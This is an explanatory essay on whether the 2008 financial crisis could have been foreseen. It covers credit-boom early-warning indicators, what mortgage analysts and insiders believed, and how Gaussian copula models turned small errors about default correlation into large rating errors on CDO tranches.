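Researchers begin with a panel, a table with one row for each country in each year. They choose an indicator, such as the growth of household debt, and a threshold. Any year when a country's indicator exceeds the threshold counts as an alarm. The alarm is a hit if a crisis begins within a stated period, often three years, and otherwise a false alarm. A crisis with no alarm before it is a miss.

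Sweden shows how strictly the alarms are judged. One measure of overheated business lending gave alarms there in 1987, 1988, 1989 and 1998, and a banking crisis began in 1991. The 1988 and 1989 alarms count as hits. The 1987 alarm counts as false because it came four years before the crisis, and the 1998 alarm counts as false because it came ten years before Sweden's next one.

A lower threshold catches more crises but also raises more false alarms. Researchers report false alarms either as the share of quiet years in which the alarm sounds or as the share of alarms that turn out to be wrong. The two measures are easy to confuse, but because crises are rare, the second can be very large even when the first is small.

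### What central bankers could read in 2002

*Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (Borio and Lowe, 2002) is the most important study from before the crisis. It covers 34 industrial and middle-income countries and 38 banking crises between 1970 and 1999. Borio and Lowe presented it to central bankers, bank supervisors and investors in Basel in March 2002, more than a year before Borio and White made a related argument at Jackson Hole.

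Borio and Lowe's main indicator is the "credit gap", the amount by which private debt, as a share of GDP, exceeds its trend. A gap can open after one year of very fast lending or several years of moderately fast lending. They calculated each year's trend using only data up to that year, because a central banker in 1985 could not have known the figures for 1990.

A credit gap threshold of 4 percentage points worked best. It signalled 79 percent of the crises within a year and gave false alarms in about 18 percent of years without a crisis. If crises begin in 4 percent of country-years, roughly the historical rate, 1,000 country-years would contain 40 crises. The threshold would signal about 32 of them and give about 173 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in six would be correct.

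Borio and Lowe then required share prices to be at least 40 percent above trend as well. This cut false alarms to about 5 percent of quiet years, but the share of crises caught fell to 42 percent. In the same thousand country-years, the combined signal would give about 17 hits and 48 false alarms, so about one alarm in four would be right. Extending the horizon to three years raised the share of crises caught to 55 percent and more than halved the ratio of noise to signal. They concluded that a credit boom or an asset boom alone may pose little threat, and that the danger comes when both happen at once.

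A sceptical official in 2002 could have pointed out weaknesses in the study. Borio and Lowe chose their thresholds after seeing which ones fitted the crises, which inflates the hit rates. They also counted a crisis as predicted even if the signal first appeared in the year the crisis began. They described the work as a first step.

They also lacked enough house price data. Long series existed for only about a dozen industrial countries, so they used share prices instead, although they thought property mattered more. This was a serious gap for the United States, where share prices fell steeply between 2000 and 2002 while house prices kept rising. A rule that required share prices far above trend would probably not have flagged the country in 2005. An official who simply applied the published formula might have felt reassured, when understanding the reasoning behind it would have led them to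 check house prices.

### The red zones

Greenwood and colleagues had house price data and twenty more years of observations, in a panel covering 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They take their crisis dates from a chronology that counts a crisis when bank shares fall by more than 30 percent amid widespread bank failures, or when depositors and other short-term lenders pull their money out of banks in a panic.

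A country is in the household "red zone" when it meets two conditions over the previous three years:

- Household debt as a share of GDP has grown by an amount in the top fifth of the whole sample, which means more than 7.6 percentage points.
- House prices, after inflation, have grown by an amount in the top third, which means more than about 13.5 percent.

The business red zone likewise requires both that business debt has risen by about 9 percent of GDP or more and that share prices have risen by about 30 percent or more after inflation.

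A crisis began within three years in 37 percent of the household cases and 45 percent of the business cases, which Greenwood and colleagues round to 40 percent. When neither credit nor asset prices had grown unusually fast, the chance of a crisis was about 7 percent. The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006. American household mortgage debt rose by an average of 13.5 percentage points of GDP every three years between 1998 and 2006, well above the red-zone threshold.

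Neither ingredient predicts much by itself. The table gives the share of country-years in which a crisis began within three years.

| Growth in house prices | Household debt growth in the middle fifth | Household debt growth in the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | 11.1% | 28.3% |
| Middle third | 3.3% | 13.1% |
| Top third | 1.4% | 36.8% |

When house prices rose fast but debt grew at an ordinary pace, a crisis followed only 1.4 percent of the time, less often than when house prices rose at a middling pace. Shiller's chart of house prices therefore had to be read together with the debt figures to give a full warning. The 28.3 percent in the top row probably has a different explanation, because a country with heavy recent borrowing and weak house prices may already be in trouble.

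Greenwood and colleagues also count how often each alarm was followed by a crisis and how many crises it preceded. Their "yellow zone" is a looser alarm that requires debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth above the bottom third.

| Alarm | Country-years with an alarm | Crisis within three years | Share of alarms that were right | Crises caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household red zone | 114 | 42 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
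| Business red zone | 75 | 34 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 61 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Both red zones | 19 | 15 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 103 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

The household alarm was false 72 times out of 114 (63%), and it missed more than half of the crises. The count also treats neighbouring years as separate alarms, so one long boom can produce several, as America's did every year from 2002 to 2006. The chronology dates the American crisis to 2007, so the alarms of 2004, 2005 and 2006 count as hits, while those of 2002 and 2003 fall outside the three-year window and count as false. Anyone who acted on the first alarm would have waited five years for the crisis.

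Booms also tend to occur in many countries at once. In 2007, about a third of the countries in the sample were in each red zone. When Greenwood and colleagues added the share of countries in the red zones to their forecasts, the estimated chance of an American crisis within three years rose from 31 percent in 2002 to 51 percent in 2006.

### Whether the signal would have worked at the time

These percentages date from more than a decade after the crash, and a rule that fits the past may fail on new cases. Researchers usually check for this with an out-of-sample test, setting the rule using one set of data and trying it on another. Greenwood and colleagues ran several such tests.

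They first recalculated the thresholds every year from 1973 onwards, using only the data up to that year. This made the signal weaker, but it was still large. Being in the household red zone raised the chance of a crisis within three years by 24 percentage points, compared with 30 in their main estimates. For the business red zone, the increase was 34 points, compared with 38.

They also stopped the analysis in 2000 so that the 2008 crisis could not influence the result. The business signal barely changed, and the household signal became stronger. When they also used thresholds from before 2000, the results weakened somewhat, because earlier booms were smaller and the lower thresholds picked up milder cases. Two other crisis chronologies gave broadly similar results. The household signal failed in developing countries, though the sample there was small.

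These are good tests, but they cannot recreate the position of an official in 2005. Nobody had yet published the red zones, and the crisis chronology behind them appeared only in 2021. Economists chose to combine household debt with house prices knowing that the two had just caused a disaster. Greenwood and colleagues reply, correctly, that the idea of credit booms ending in crises is much older than 2008. Borio and Lowe had already tested a version of it. Greenwood and colleagues claim only that economists could have understood the danger better "if they had asked the right questions".

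In the years just before the crash, the household signal's record was getting worse. Many countries were in the red zone but had not yet had their crises, so each new year added false alarms and no hits. The evidence for the signal therefore looked weaker shortly before 2008 than it had in the late 1990s, and a careful statistician might well have trusted it less.

By 2005, central bankers had a published finding that credit booms combined with asset booms raise the risk of a banking crisis, and a rough idea of how often such alarms are wrong. They did not have a figure of 40 percent for the United States, and although someone could have calculated a similar one, that would have required collecting data on house prices and household debt for dozens of countries.

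### Why some countries suffered more than others

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, were much more pessimistic about early-warning systems. They tried to use conditions measurable by 2006 to explain why the crisis hit some countries harder than others.

They measured how badly each country suffered by combining output growth with the changes in its share prices, exchange rate and credit rating, all over 2008 or shortly afterwards. They treated these four measures as imperfect signs of the severity of the crisis. They then tested whether more than sixty possible causes, including bank regulation, credit growth, government debt and the quality of institutions, could explain that severity across 107 countries. The tests allowed for each country's population and income.

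Of the possible causes tested, only the rise in share prices before the crisis held up reliably. The rise in property prices between 2003 and 2006 had no detectable effect. In *Predicting Crises, Part II* (2009), a shorter account of the research, Rose and Spiegel add that countries with large trade and payments deficits, or small reserves relative to their short-term debt, also tended to fare worse. They found weaker evidence that fast credit growth and heavily indebted banks mattered.

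This result is compatible with the red zones because the two studies address different problems. Greenwood and colleagues estimate how likely a banking crisis is to begin in a given country in the next three years, using evidence that includes decades without a crisis. Rose and Spiegel try to rank countries by the damage they suffered in a year when a crisis did happen.

Suppose an alarm for credit and house price booms rarely sounds in any of ten countries. One year it sounds in four of them, and two years later all ten have equally severe crises. The alarm would have been valuable for predicting when the crises would come but useless for ranking the countries by severity, because the six without a boom suffered as much as the four with one.

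Germany was far from either red zone in 2007, yet it had a banking crisis in 2008. When Greenwood and colleagues accounted for booms in other countries, they estimated Germany's risk in 2007 at 37 percent. Rose and Spiegel deliberately left out links between countries, and they list contagion from America as one possible reason for their failure. The other two are that a single global shock hit countries regardless of their own policies, or that the crisis had different causes in different countries.

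The way the crisis's severity was measured may also explain some of the failure. Japan's output fell sharply around the end of 2008, but the yen rose as investors unwound their bets against it, so the combined measure makes Japan look relatively unharmed. Rose and Spiegel treat this as a warning about the method.

They go too far when they argue that a warning system must be able to rank countries to be useful. A central bank can benefit from knowing that risk is unusually high even if nobody can predict which countries will suffer most. Their results do undermine the use of domestic statistics to judge whether a country's banks are safe. A German supervisor who saw steady house prices and modest borrowing at home would have been wrong to conclude that German banks were safe.

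### What a 40 percent risk is worth

The value of a policy against a credit boom depends on the chance of a crisis, the share of that risk the policy removes, and the damage a crisis would do:

value of the policy = chance of a crisis × share of the risk removed × cost of a crisis

Suppose that a crisis costs 10 percent of one year's output and that the policy removes a third of the risk. At a 40 percent risk, the policy is worth 0.40 × 1/3 × 10, or about 1.3 percent of a year's output. At the normal risk of 7 percent, it is worth about 0.2 percent. A policy that cost 0.3 percent of output a year for three years, or 0.9 percent in total, would therefore be worthwhile only in the red zone. Even in the red zone, it would turn out to have been unnecessary most of the time.

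The assumed cost of 10 percent is probably too low. Sufi and Taylor (2021) estimate in *Financial crises*, a research survey, that output per person in rich countries is 3.3 percent below its earlier trend one year after a crisis begins and 5.7 percent below after six. The six yearly shortfalls add up to about 30 percent of a year's output. Greenwood and colleagues use 150 percent, based on studies in which output never returns to its earlier trend.

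| Cost of a crisis, as a share of one year's output | Most the policy is worth at a 40% risk | Most the policy is worth at a 7% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| 150% | 20% | 3.5% |

The share of risk that a policy removes is much harder to estimate, and Greenwood and colleagues say that no rigorous figures exist. If the policy removes only a thirtieth of the risk, every value in the table falls by nine-tenths. Sufi and Taylor add that part of the damage after a crisis comes from the debts and bad investments of the boom. A policy that only stopped the panic would therefore leave some of the harm in place, while one that restrained the boom might reduce both the panic and that remaining harm.

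Greenwood and colleagues also consider a hypothetical policy that would make a coming crisis 30 percent less severe, but would lower output by 1 percent for two years if no crisis was coming. They find that the best threshold for acting would catch 68 percent of crises, but only about 31 percent of its alarms would be right. Never acting would make sense only if the policy reduced the severity of a crisis by about 2 percent or less.

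One of their arguments for acting is weaker. They note that output grew at a fairly normal rate after false alarms, and take this as a hint that false alarms do little harm. But a false alarm does harm when a government acts on it. If those booms ended harmlessly, restraining them would have sacrificed real output. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the statistics count an alarm as false if a government heeds it and prevents the crisis.

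The figures give some support to Kohn's reluctance to raise interest rates against a boom. If a crisis reduced output by 10 percent, a rate rise that reduced it by 2 percent would not have been worthwhile even at a 40 percent risk of crisis. The rise might have been worthwhile if a crisis reduced output by 30 percent, but nobody in 2005 could be sure which figure was closer. Borio and Lowe had suggested that bank supervisors could act on weaker evidence than central banks, partly because the public would criticise them less for a mistake.

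Supervisors could have taken less disruptive measures, such as making banks hold more capital, limiting the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, or sending examiners into subprime lenders, as Gramlich had proposed. An alarm that is wrong six times in ten is enough to justify such steps, provided that they do little harm and officials can reverse them. It is also a good reason to find out which banks would lose most if house prices fell, which officials cannot learn from national figures on debt and house prices.

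## Analysts' forecasts and insiders' own money: what mortgage investors believed

The banks that made and sold mortgage securities received monthly records on individual loans, which were much more detailed than national statistics, and employed analysts to forecast defaults from them. These forecasts, and what people in the business did with their own money, help show whether the industry missed the danger or saw it and went ahead anyway.

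Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, tried to "travel back to 2005" in two ways. They forecast foreclosures using only the data available then, and they read what analysts wrote at the time. To separate two possible mistakes, they split the rise in foreclosures into two parts:

rise in foreclosures = sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices × change in house prices

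Mortgage investors could have misjudged the risk by expecting borrowers to keep paying after house prices fell, or by expecting prices not to fall.

### Forecasting from the data of 2004

To test the first part, Gerardi and colleagues built default models like the industry's, using data through the end of 2004, and then fed in the house prices that actually followed. This simulated a forecaster who knew future prices but had to estimate from old data how borrowers would respond to them.

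It was hard to predict how foreclosures would respond to falling house prices because prices have little effect while borrowers in trouble can still sell or refinance. Once the house is worth less than the loan, they can no longer do either, and foreclosures climb steeply. The industry's standard database covered few loans from before 2000 and almost no periods of falling prices. It also tracked loans instead of people, so someone who refinanced twice and then lost the house appeared as two repaid loans and one failure.

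Massachusetts property records had neither problem. They tracked each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure, and they covered the slump of the early 1990s, after the state's house prices had fallen by more than 20 percent. The records were public, but Gerardi and colleagues found no sign that the industry made much use of them. The table shows the models' forecasts as a share of the actual foreclosure rate among the state's subprime home buyers through the end of 2007.

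| Data behind the model | Homes bought in 2004 | Homes bought in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004, rising prices only | About 85% | 63% |
| 1990–2004, including the slump | Just over half | About a third |

The model that included a slump did worse. Few people had bought homes with subprime loans in the early 1990s, so the longer record understated how risky such buyers would be. Their estimated foreclosure risk was 3.4 times that of prime buyers, compared with 5.5 times in the shorter record. The shorter record contained almost no owners who owed more than their house was worth, but the model based on it extrapolated from owners who owed slightly less.

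Nicholas Souleles, an economist whose comments appeared with the paper, pointed out that this extension depended on the assumed shape of the curve, and that no analyst could have known in advance which shape would work. Gerardi and colleagues also admit that anyone who wanted a low forecast could have chosen a model that produced one. Still, ordinary data and methods pointed to a sharp rise in foreclosures if house prices fell, though a smaller rise than the one that occurred.

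Looser lending explains less of the rise in defaults than one might expect. Loans with little or no deposit grew from roughly 10 percent of subprime lending in 2000 to over 50 percent in 2006. Yet a model built on the loans of 1999 to 2004 predicted that 4.55 percent of the 2005 and 2006 loans would default within a year, almost the same as the 4.60 percent for the earlier loans. The actual figure was 9.28 percent, about twice what the model predicted.

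Investors could not see all of the deterioration. Borrowers recorded as owing exactly 80 percent of the house's value defaulted more often than those recorded as owing slightly more, probably because many had a second mortgage that was missing from the data. Souleles thought the study might understate the effect of lending standards because it tested only a few combinations of risky features.

### What the banks' analysts wrote

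For the second method, Gerardi and colleagues read research reports that five large banks wrote for investors between 2004 and 2006. Their paper disguised which bank wrote each report, but Foote and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, later named several of the banks.

The analysts understood how much house prices mattered. A UBS presentation on subprime securities in September 2005 was subtitled "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices". In April 2006, JPMorgan's analysts had no national fall in prices to study, so they compared cities. Borrowers were behind on 20 percent of loans in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen by 6 percent since the loans were made, and on 2 percent in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen by 88 percent. Extending JPMorgan's estimates to a 20 percent fall in prices gives a delinquency rate of 35 percent. By 2008, prices had fallen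 by about that much, and the rate on comparable loans was 39 percent.

The reports also show that people in the market knew how thin their data were. In June 2005, analysts at one of the disguised banks declined to forecast losses for price falls of more than 2.5 percent a year, because their data contained "no meaningful home price declines". By December they had modelled a fall of 30 percent on the coasts and 10 percent inland. They told clients that the rating agency Standard & Poor's had underestimated the losses in that case by more than half.

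The same December report called the risk of a national fall in house prices "remote", because prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1972. Analysts at another of the five banks had already objected that this was true only before adjusting for inflation. The report's analysts were right about how much damage a fall would do, but they still advised investors not to worry about one.

### Lehman's five scenarios

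In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers took a typical pool of subprime loans made that year and estimated the share of the money that investors would lose under five paths for house prices. They also gave each path a probability.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year for the life of the pool | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8% a year for the life of the pool | 15% | 3.2% |
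| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | No change for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The loss estimates held up well. Over the next three years, house prices fell slightly more than in the meltdown scenario, where the total fall was about 14 percent. In 2008, market prices implied losses of 17 to 22 percent on similar pools, depending on the assumptions. By 2012, after prices had fallen further, the forecast was about 22 percent.

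The probabilities look much worse. Lehman's analysts gave a fall in house prices a 5 percent chance and thought growth of 8 percent a year or more was six times as likely. Foote and colleagues point out that American house prices had grown by only about 1 percent a year after inflation over the long run, so even the analysts' base case was optimistic. Prices did fall, but one outcome cannot prove that a 5 percent estimate was wrong. Gerardi and colleagues add that economists were still arguing in 2005 about whether houses were overpriced.

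Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of 6.0 percent. The next table raises the chance of a meltdown and keeps the probabilities of the other four scenarios in their original proportions. The last column replaces Lehman's 17.1 percent with the later estimate of 22 percent.

| Chance of a meltdown | Expected loss | Expected loss if a meltdown costs 22% |
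|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| 40% | 10.1% | 12.1% |

In the study by Greenwood and colleagues, a banking crisis followed a household credit boom roughly 40 percent of the time, although a banking crisis is a different event from a fall in house prices. Even with a 40 percent chance of a fall in house prices, the expected loss does not double. Subprime borrowers also paid several percentage points more in interest each year than prime borrowers, which would have covered a good part of that loss. For someone who owned an equal share of the whole pool, Lehman's optimism was costly but not ruinous.

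It mattered far more to the owners of particular tranches, because all the loans depended on the same house prices. The lowest-rated tranches would lose everything in the pessimistic scenario, and all but the highest-rated would have massive losses in the meltdown.

Lehman's table implies a default correlation of about 0.05 if we make two assumptions. The first is that lenders recover half of each failed loan, which makes the foreclosure rate twice the loss rate. The second is that borrowers default independently of one another for any given level of house prices. The average foreclosure rate is then 12.0 percent, and the chance that two particular loans both fail is 2.0 percent, compared with 1.4 percent if their defaults were unrelated.

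Suppose two middling tranches from different pools, each rated BBB for example, both fail in a meltdown and at no other time. Each has a 5 percent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is also 5 percent, so their default correlation is 1. A CDO that holds a hundred such tranches has a 5 percent chance of losing nearly everything, so it is no safer than any one of them. Over five years, that is about 1 percent a year, more than the 0.75 percent that marked the bottom of investment grade in Fitch's historical figures.

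Real pools differed from one another, so the true correlation between tranches was below 1. But the calculation needs no data on past tranche defaults and no view of house prices more pessimistic than Lehman's. Anyone who accepted the table had reason to doubt that a CDO made of BBB tranches could contain much AAA debt. None of the analysts' reports that Gerardi and colleagues found from 2005 and 2006 laid out the whole argument, although one bank warned in October 2005 that a mere downgrade of highly rated securities "may be disastrous" for investors who had to value them at market prices.

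### The investors who bet against mortgages

A few investors bet that the same market would fall. The most successful was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had specialised in company mergers and had never traded mortgages. In 2006 and 2007 he bought billions of dollars of insurance against defaults on subprime securities, and he made $15 billion when the securities failed.

Paulson and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini found that house prices had risen by 1.4 percent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000, and by over 7 percent a year in the next five years. They concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40 percent to return to their trend. If prices were on trend in 2000, these growth rates alone imply a fall of about 24 percent, but even that is much larger than the fall in Lehman's "meltdown" scenario.

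Michael Burry, a doctor turned fund manager, made almost $1 billion for his fund in a similar way. He read dozens of the legal documents that came with mortgage securities to find the worst pools to bet against. Paulson relied on house prices and Burry also studied the loans, but both used information any investor could get.

These bets show that the data allowed a different view, but not that it was the most reasonable view in 2006, because the bets and warnings that became famous are the ones that turned out to be right. Paulson and Burry also did not need to think a crash was likely. If insurance on a security costs 5 percent of its value in total and pays the full value when it fails, buying it is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance of failure is above 5 percent.

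The price of that insurance indicates that other investors, who had money at stake, were about as calm as the analysts. The cost of insuring BBB-rated securities backed by loans from 2005 stayed flat throughout 2006 and began to rise only in early 2007.

Deborah Lucas, an economist who also commented on the paper by Gerardi and colleagues, explained this calm differently. By 2004, the extra interest that investors demanded on risky company debt had fallen to less than half its historical average, even though companies were issuing more of the riskiest kind. Lucas inferred that investors had seen the risk and were unusually willing to accept it. A low price for insurance can mean either that investors expect few losses or that they don't much mind bearing them.

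Lucas also doubted that the banks' reports showed what anyone believed. Banks use research reports to help sell securities, and giving a high probability of a housing crash would have amounted to advising clients to sell theirs. This objection applies mainly to Lehman's probabilities. Analysts trying to sell securities had no reason to exaggerate the losses in a meltdown, so they probably believed the 17.1 percent figure.

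### Managers' own homes

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked for evidence of insiders' beliefs that did not depend on what banks published. They reasoned that a bonus gives someone a reason to sell bad mortgage securities, but not to overpay for their own house. If people in the business knew that a crash was coming, they should have protected themselves in their own housing decisions.

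"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" traced 400 people who worked on mortgage securities, using the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents and managing directors, chosen because people at that level priced and traded the securities. Public records showed every home each person bought or sold between 2000 and 2010.

The study compared the mortgage managers with two other groups of 400 people each. The first was analysts who covered the shares of large companies other than housebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also earned well in the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The second was lawyers outside real estate, matched to the mortgage managers by age and location.

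Cheng and colleagues looked for four signs that the managers knew what was coming:

- They sold homes or moved to cheaper ones between 2004 and 2006.
- They avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones in those years.
- Their purchases and sales over the decade made more money, compared with simply keeping the homes they had owned in 2000.
- They bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, because they expected the good years to end.

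They found little evidence of any of the four. The managers increased their exposure to housing during the boom, mainly by buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones, and did so more in Southern California, where the boom was bigger, than around New York. Their results over the decade were significantly worse than the comparison groups', and managers whose firms sold the securities did particularly badly. Many of the homes they bought between 2004 and 2006 were back on the market by 2009, which suggests that they also expected their high incomes to last.

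In an early draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the mortgage managers did. The draft was marked as preliminary, but if that result is sound, some people close to the housing market saw more than the managers did.

A home purchase is an imperfect measure of what the managers believed about the housing market. They bought in wealthy areas, and might have expected subprime borrowers elsewhere to default without expecting prices to fall in their own neighborhoods. They also bought homes to live in. Some may have hedged in ways that property records do not show, although betting against house prices was difficult and expensive for individuals.

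The most important limit is that the study tested whether the managers knew a crash was likely and imminent. The results are strong evidence that they did not, but much weaker evidence that they didn't see a 10 or 20 percent risk of a crash, since plenty of sensible people would still buy a house at those odds.

### Distorted beliefs or bad incentives

Foote and colleagues use this evidence to argue that the crisis came from distorted beliefs about house prices. A lender who expects prices to keep rising has little need to check a borrower's income. Investors who bought loans without proof of income knew the proof was missing, because the sellers marked such loans with a code. The firms closest to the mortgage business also lost heavily.

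Foote and colleagues compare the rival theory, that insiders deceived investors, to the sale of a used car with a broken odometer. The buyer can't check the mileage, suspects the worst and offers less. By the same logic, investors would have avoided mortgage securities if they had feared deception, but they bought more and more of them.

This theory does not explain why people became so optimistic, or why it happened in the 2000s, and Foote and colleagues say economists do not know. Cheng and colleagues point to one possible mechanism, proposed by the economists Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in which people judge risks by the outcomes that come readily to mind and leave out unlikely ones. If investors also want safe assets, banks will supply securities that are safe in every case the investors have considered, and the extra lending pushes house prices higher. Lehman's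 table only partly fits this account. Lehman's analysts considered a meltdown and calculated the losses, but their report did not discuss the consequences.

Others put incentives first. *Why Housing?* (2012), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, attributes the bubble to the shift from securities issued by government-backed agencies to those issued by private firms. It argues that investors could not easily judge the private securities and that intermediaries exploited this for short-term gain. In the discussion of the paper by Gerardi and colleagues, the economist Charles Schultze said that employees had reason to take the risk if they could expect four or five years of bonuses while prices rose and would miss only one or two when prices fell. Cheng and colleagues accept that ample evidence shows lenders screened subprime borrowers less carefully when they could sell the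 loans.

The best reply to the evidence from home purchases is that incentives can shape beliefs. A manager whose income depends on rising house prices has good reason not to question that rise, and may end up sincerely optimistic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish this kind of optimism from any other.

Mortgage managers bought homes themselves, which makes it hard to believe that insiders knew a crash was coming and unloaded the losses on others. Nor was it impossible to work out what a fall in prices would do, since several banks did so. The evidence still fits a milder version of the incentives theory. A mortgage manager who sincerely believed Lehman's 5 percent estimate could reasonably buy a second home, because a 5 percent risk is acceptable for a house. That risk is far too high for a security sold as almost risk-free, but a manager paid by the year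 had little reason to point this out.

The two theories also lead to different remedies. If bad incentives were to blame, a rule that makes sellers keep part of each security should help. If the sellers were sincerely optimistic, they would have gladly kept their share. Foote and colleagues conclude that it would be better to build a mortgage system that can survive a large fall in house prices.

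Even Foote and colleagues think that incentives may have mattered inside the banks. In 2005, mortgage analysts at UBS published reports showing that a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB tranches of subprime pools. UBS was also creating and investing in CDOs made from such tranches. CDO analysts worked separately and relied on market data, including the price of default insurance, from years without a national fall in house prices. These data suggested that the tranches would rarely fail together. Foote and colleagues do not know why the mortgage analysts failed to warn their colleagues, but suggest that those who saw the danger may have had no reason to speak up, or that nobody listened to them.

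## Mathematical models: how errors about default correlation grow, and whether data could correct them

Anyone who rated or priced a CDO, including the analysts at UBS, needed an estimate of how often the debts in it would fail together. Rating agencies and banks commonly put this estimate into a formula called the Gaussian copula, which gave a probability of loss for each tranche. A small error in the estimate could cause a very large error in that probability, and better statistics could only partly reduce such errors.

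### The Gaussian copula

Heitfield (2008), in *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations*, sets out a simple version of the formula. Each bond has a score, Y, which nobody observes directly, and the bond defaults if its score falls below a threshold:

Y = √ρ × X + √(1 − ρ) × E

- X is the shared factor, a single random draw that affects every bond in the pool. For mortgages, it might stand for the national economy or house prices.
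- E is private luck, a separate random draw for each bond. A borrower's illness or job loss belongs here.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of the shared factor. At 0 the bonds default independently, and at 1 they all default together or not at all.
- The threshold depends on the default probability. A normally distributed score falls below −1.645 in 5 percent of cases, so that is the threshold for a bond with a 5 percent chance of default.

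For company debt, the score stands for the value of the company's assets, and the company defaults when they are worth too little to cover its debts.

The next table applies the formula to a very large pool of bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of default. It gives the share of the pool that defaults in good and bad periods. The last row converts each ρ into the default correlation used in the two-bond example.

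| Shared factor X | ρ = 0.04 | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good period) | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 0 (middling period) | 4.7% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| −1 (bad period) | 7.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| −2 (very bad period) | 10.2% | 20.1% | 28.9% |
| Default correlation | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

X falls to −2 or lower in about one period in 44. The average default rate is 5 percent in every column, but a higher ρ raises the rate in bad periods and lowers it in ordinary ones. With ρ at 0.20, about 65 percent of periods have fewer defaults than average. Several years in a row with few defaults are therefore weak evidence that correlation is low.

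The last row matters because people use "correlation" for both ρ, which links the scores, and the resulting correlation between defaults, which is much smaller. Lehman's five scenarios imply a default correlation of about 0.05, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.13.

The formula gives X a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare, and the same weight in good times and bad. Heitfield notes that such models, when they fit ordinary conditions, appear to understate the chance of extreme losses. His version also assumes that investors recover as much from a failed bond in a bad period as in a good one. In a housing slump they usually recover less, because lenders are selling many foreclosed houses at once. Before 2008, researchers had published extensions that dealt with some of these faults.

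The formula also leaves out the possibility that one default causes another, although foreclosures can do this by pushing down the prices of neighbouring houses. It has no terms for house prices or lending standards, so an analyst who wants to account for them has to decide how they affect X, ρ and the threshold.

In a large pool, the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so X alone decides whether the senior tranche fails. Coval and colleagues conclude that investors in senior tranches were in effect selling insurance against a severe downturn. They contrast these tranches with catastrophe bonds, which default after a natural disaster such as a hurricane. A senior tranche and a hurricane bond with the same chance of default can have the same rating. But a hurricane is equally likely in good and bad economic years, while the tranche fails when the investor's other assets are also losing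 value. A bank could therefore have a correct rating for each of its hundred AAA tranches and still be badly wrong about the chance of losing money on all of them at once.

### Slicing twice

The two-bond example shows how correlation affects one round of slicing. Many mortgage CDOs involved two.

When the two bonds default independently, the junior tranche fails 19 percent of the time. Suppose an issuer combines the junior tranches from two such pools and slices them again. The new senior tranche fails only if both junior tranches fail, which happens 3.6 percent of the time (0.19 × 0.19) if the pools are independent. The issuer has turned two tranches that are each nearly twice as risky as the original bonds into a security about a third as risky as those bonds. But if the two junior tranches always fail together, the new senior tranche fails 19 percent of the time.

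| Default correlation between the two junior tranches | New senior tranche fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.3% |
| 1 | 19.0% |

After one round of slicing, the senior tranche can't be riskier than the bonds, because it defaults only if both bonds do. But after a second round, the new senior tranche is riskier than the underlying bonds if the correlation between the two junior tranches exceeds about 0.42.

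This can happen even if each pool is perfectly diversified. Suppose two pools each hold one loan from Nevada and one from Florida. Loans in different states default independently, but loans in the same state always default together. An analyst who examines either pool finds no correlation inside it, but the two pools always fail together because they contain the same two risks.

### Forty pools of bonds

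Coval and colleagues simulated larger structures. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half the value of any bond that did. They set the correlation at 0.20 between bonds in the same pool and at zero between bonds in different pools.

In each pool, a junior tranche bore the first 6 percent of losses, a "mezzanine" (middle) tranche bore the next 6 percent, and a senior tranche bore the rest. Coval and colleagues then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it into tranches at the same points. Each original mezzanine tranche had a 2.07 percent chance of a loss, which was low enough for a rating of BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared almost never lost anything, so its rating was AAA.

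They next changed one setting at a time, as if the analyst had estimated it wrongly.

| Setting | Senior tranche of an ordinary CDO | Mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.20, default probability 5% | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation 0.40 | A+ | B+ |
| Correlation 0.60 | BBB− | C |
| Default probability 7.5% | AAA | BBB− |
| Default probability 10% | A+ | Below the scale |

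Raising the correlation to 0.60 cut the expected payoff of the CDO-squared's mezzanine tranche by 25 percent, while doubling the default probability to 10 percent cut it by half. In this experiment, misjudging how often bonds default did at least as much harm as misjudging how often they default together.

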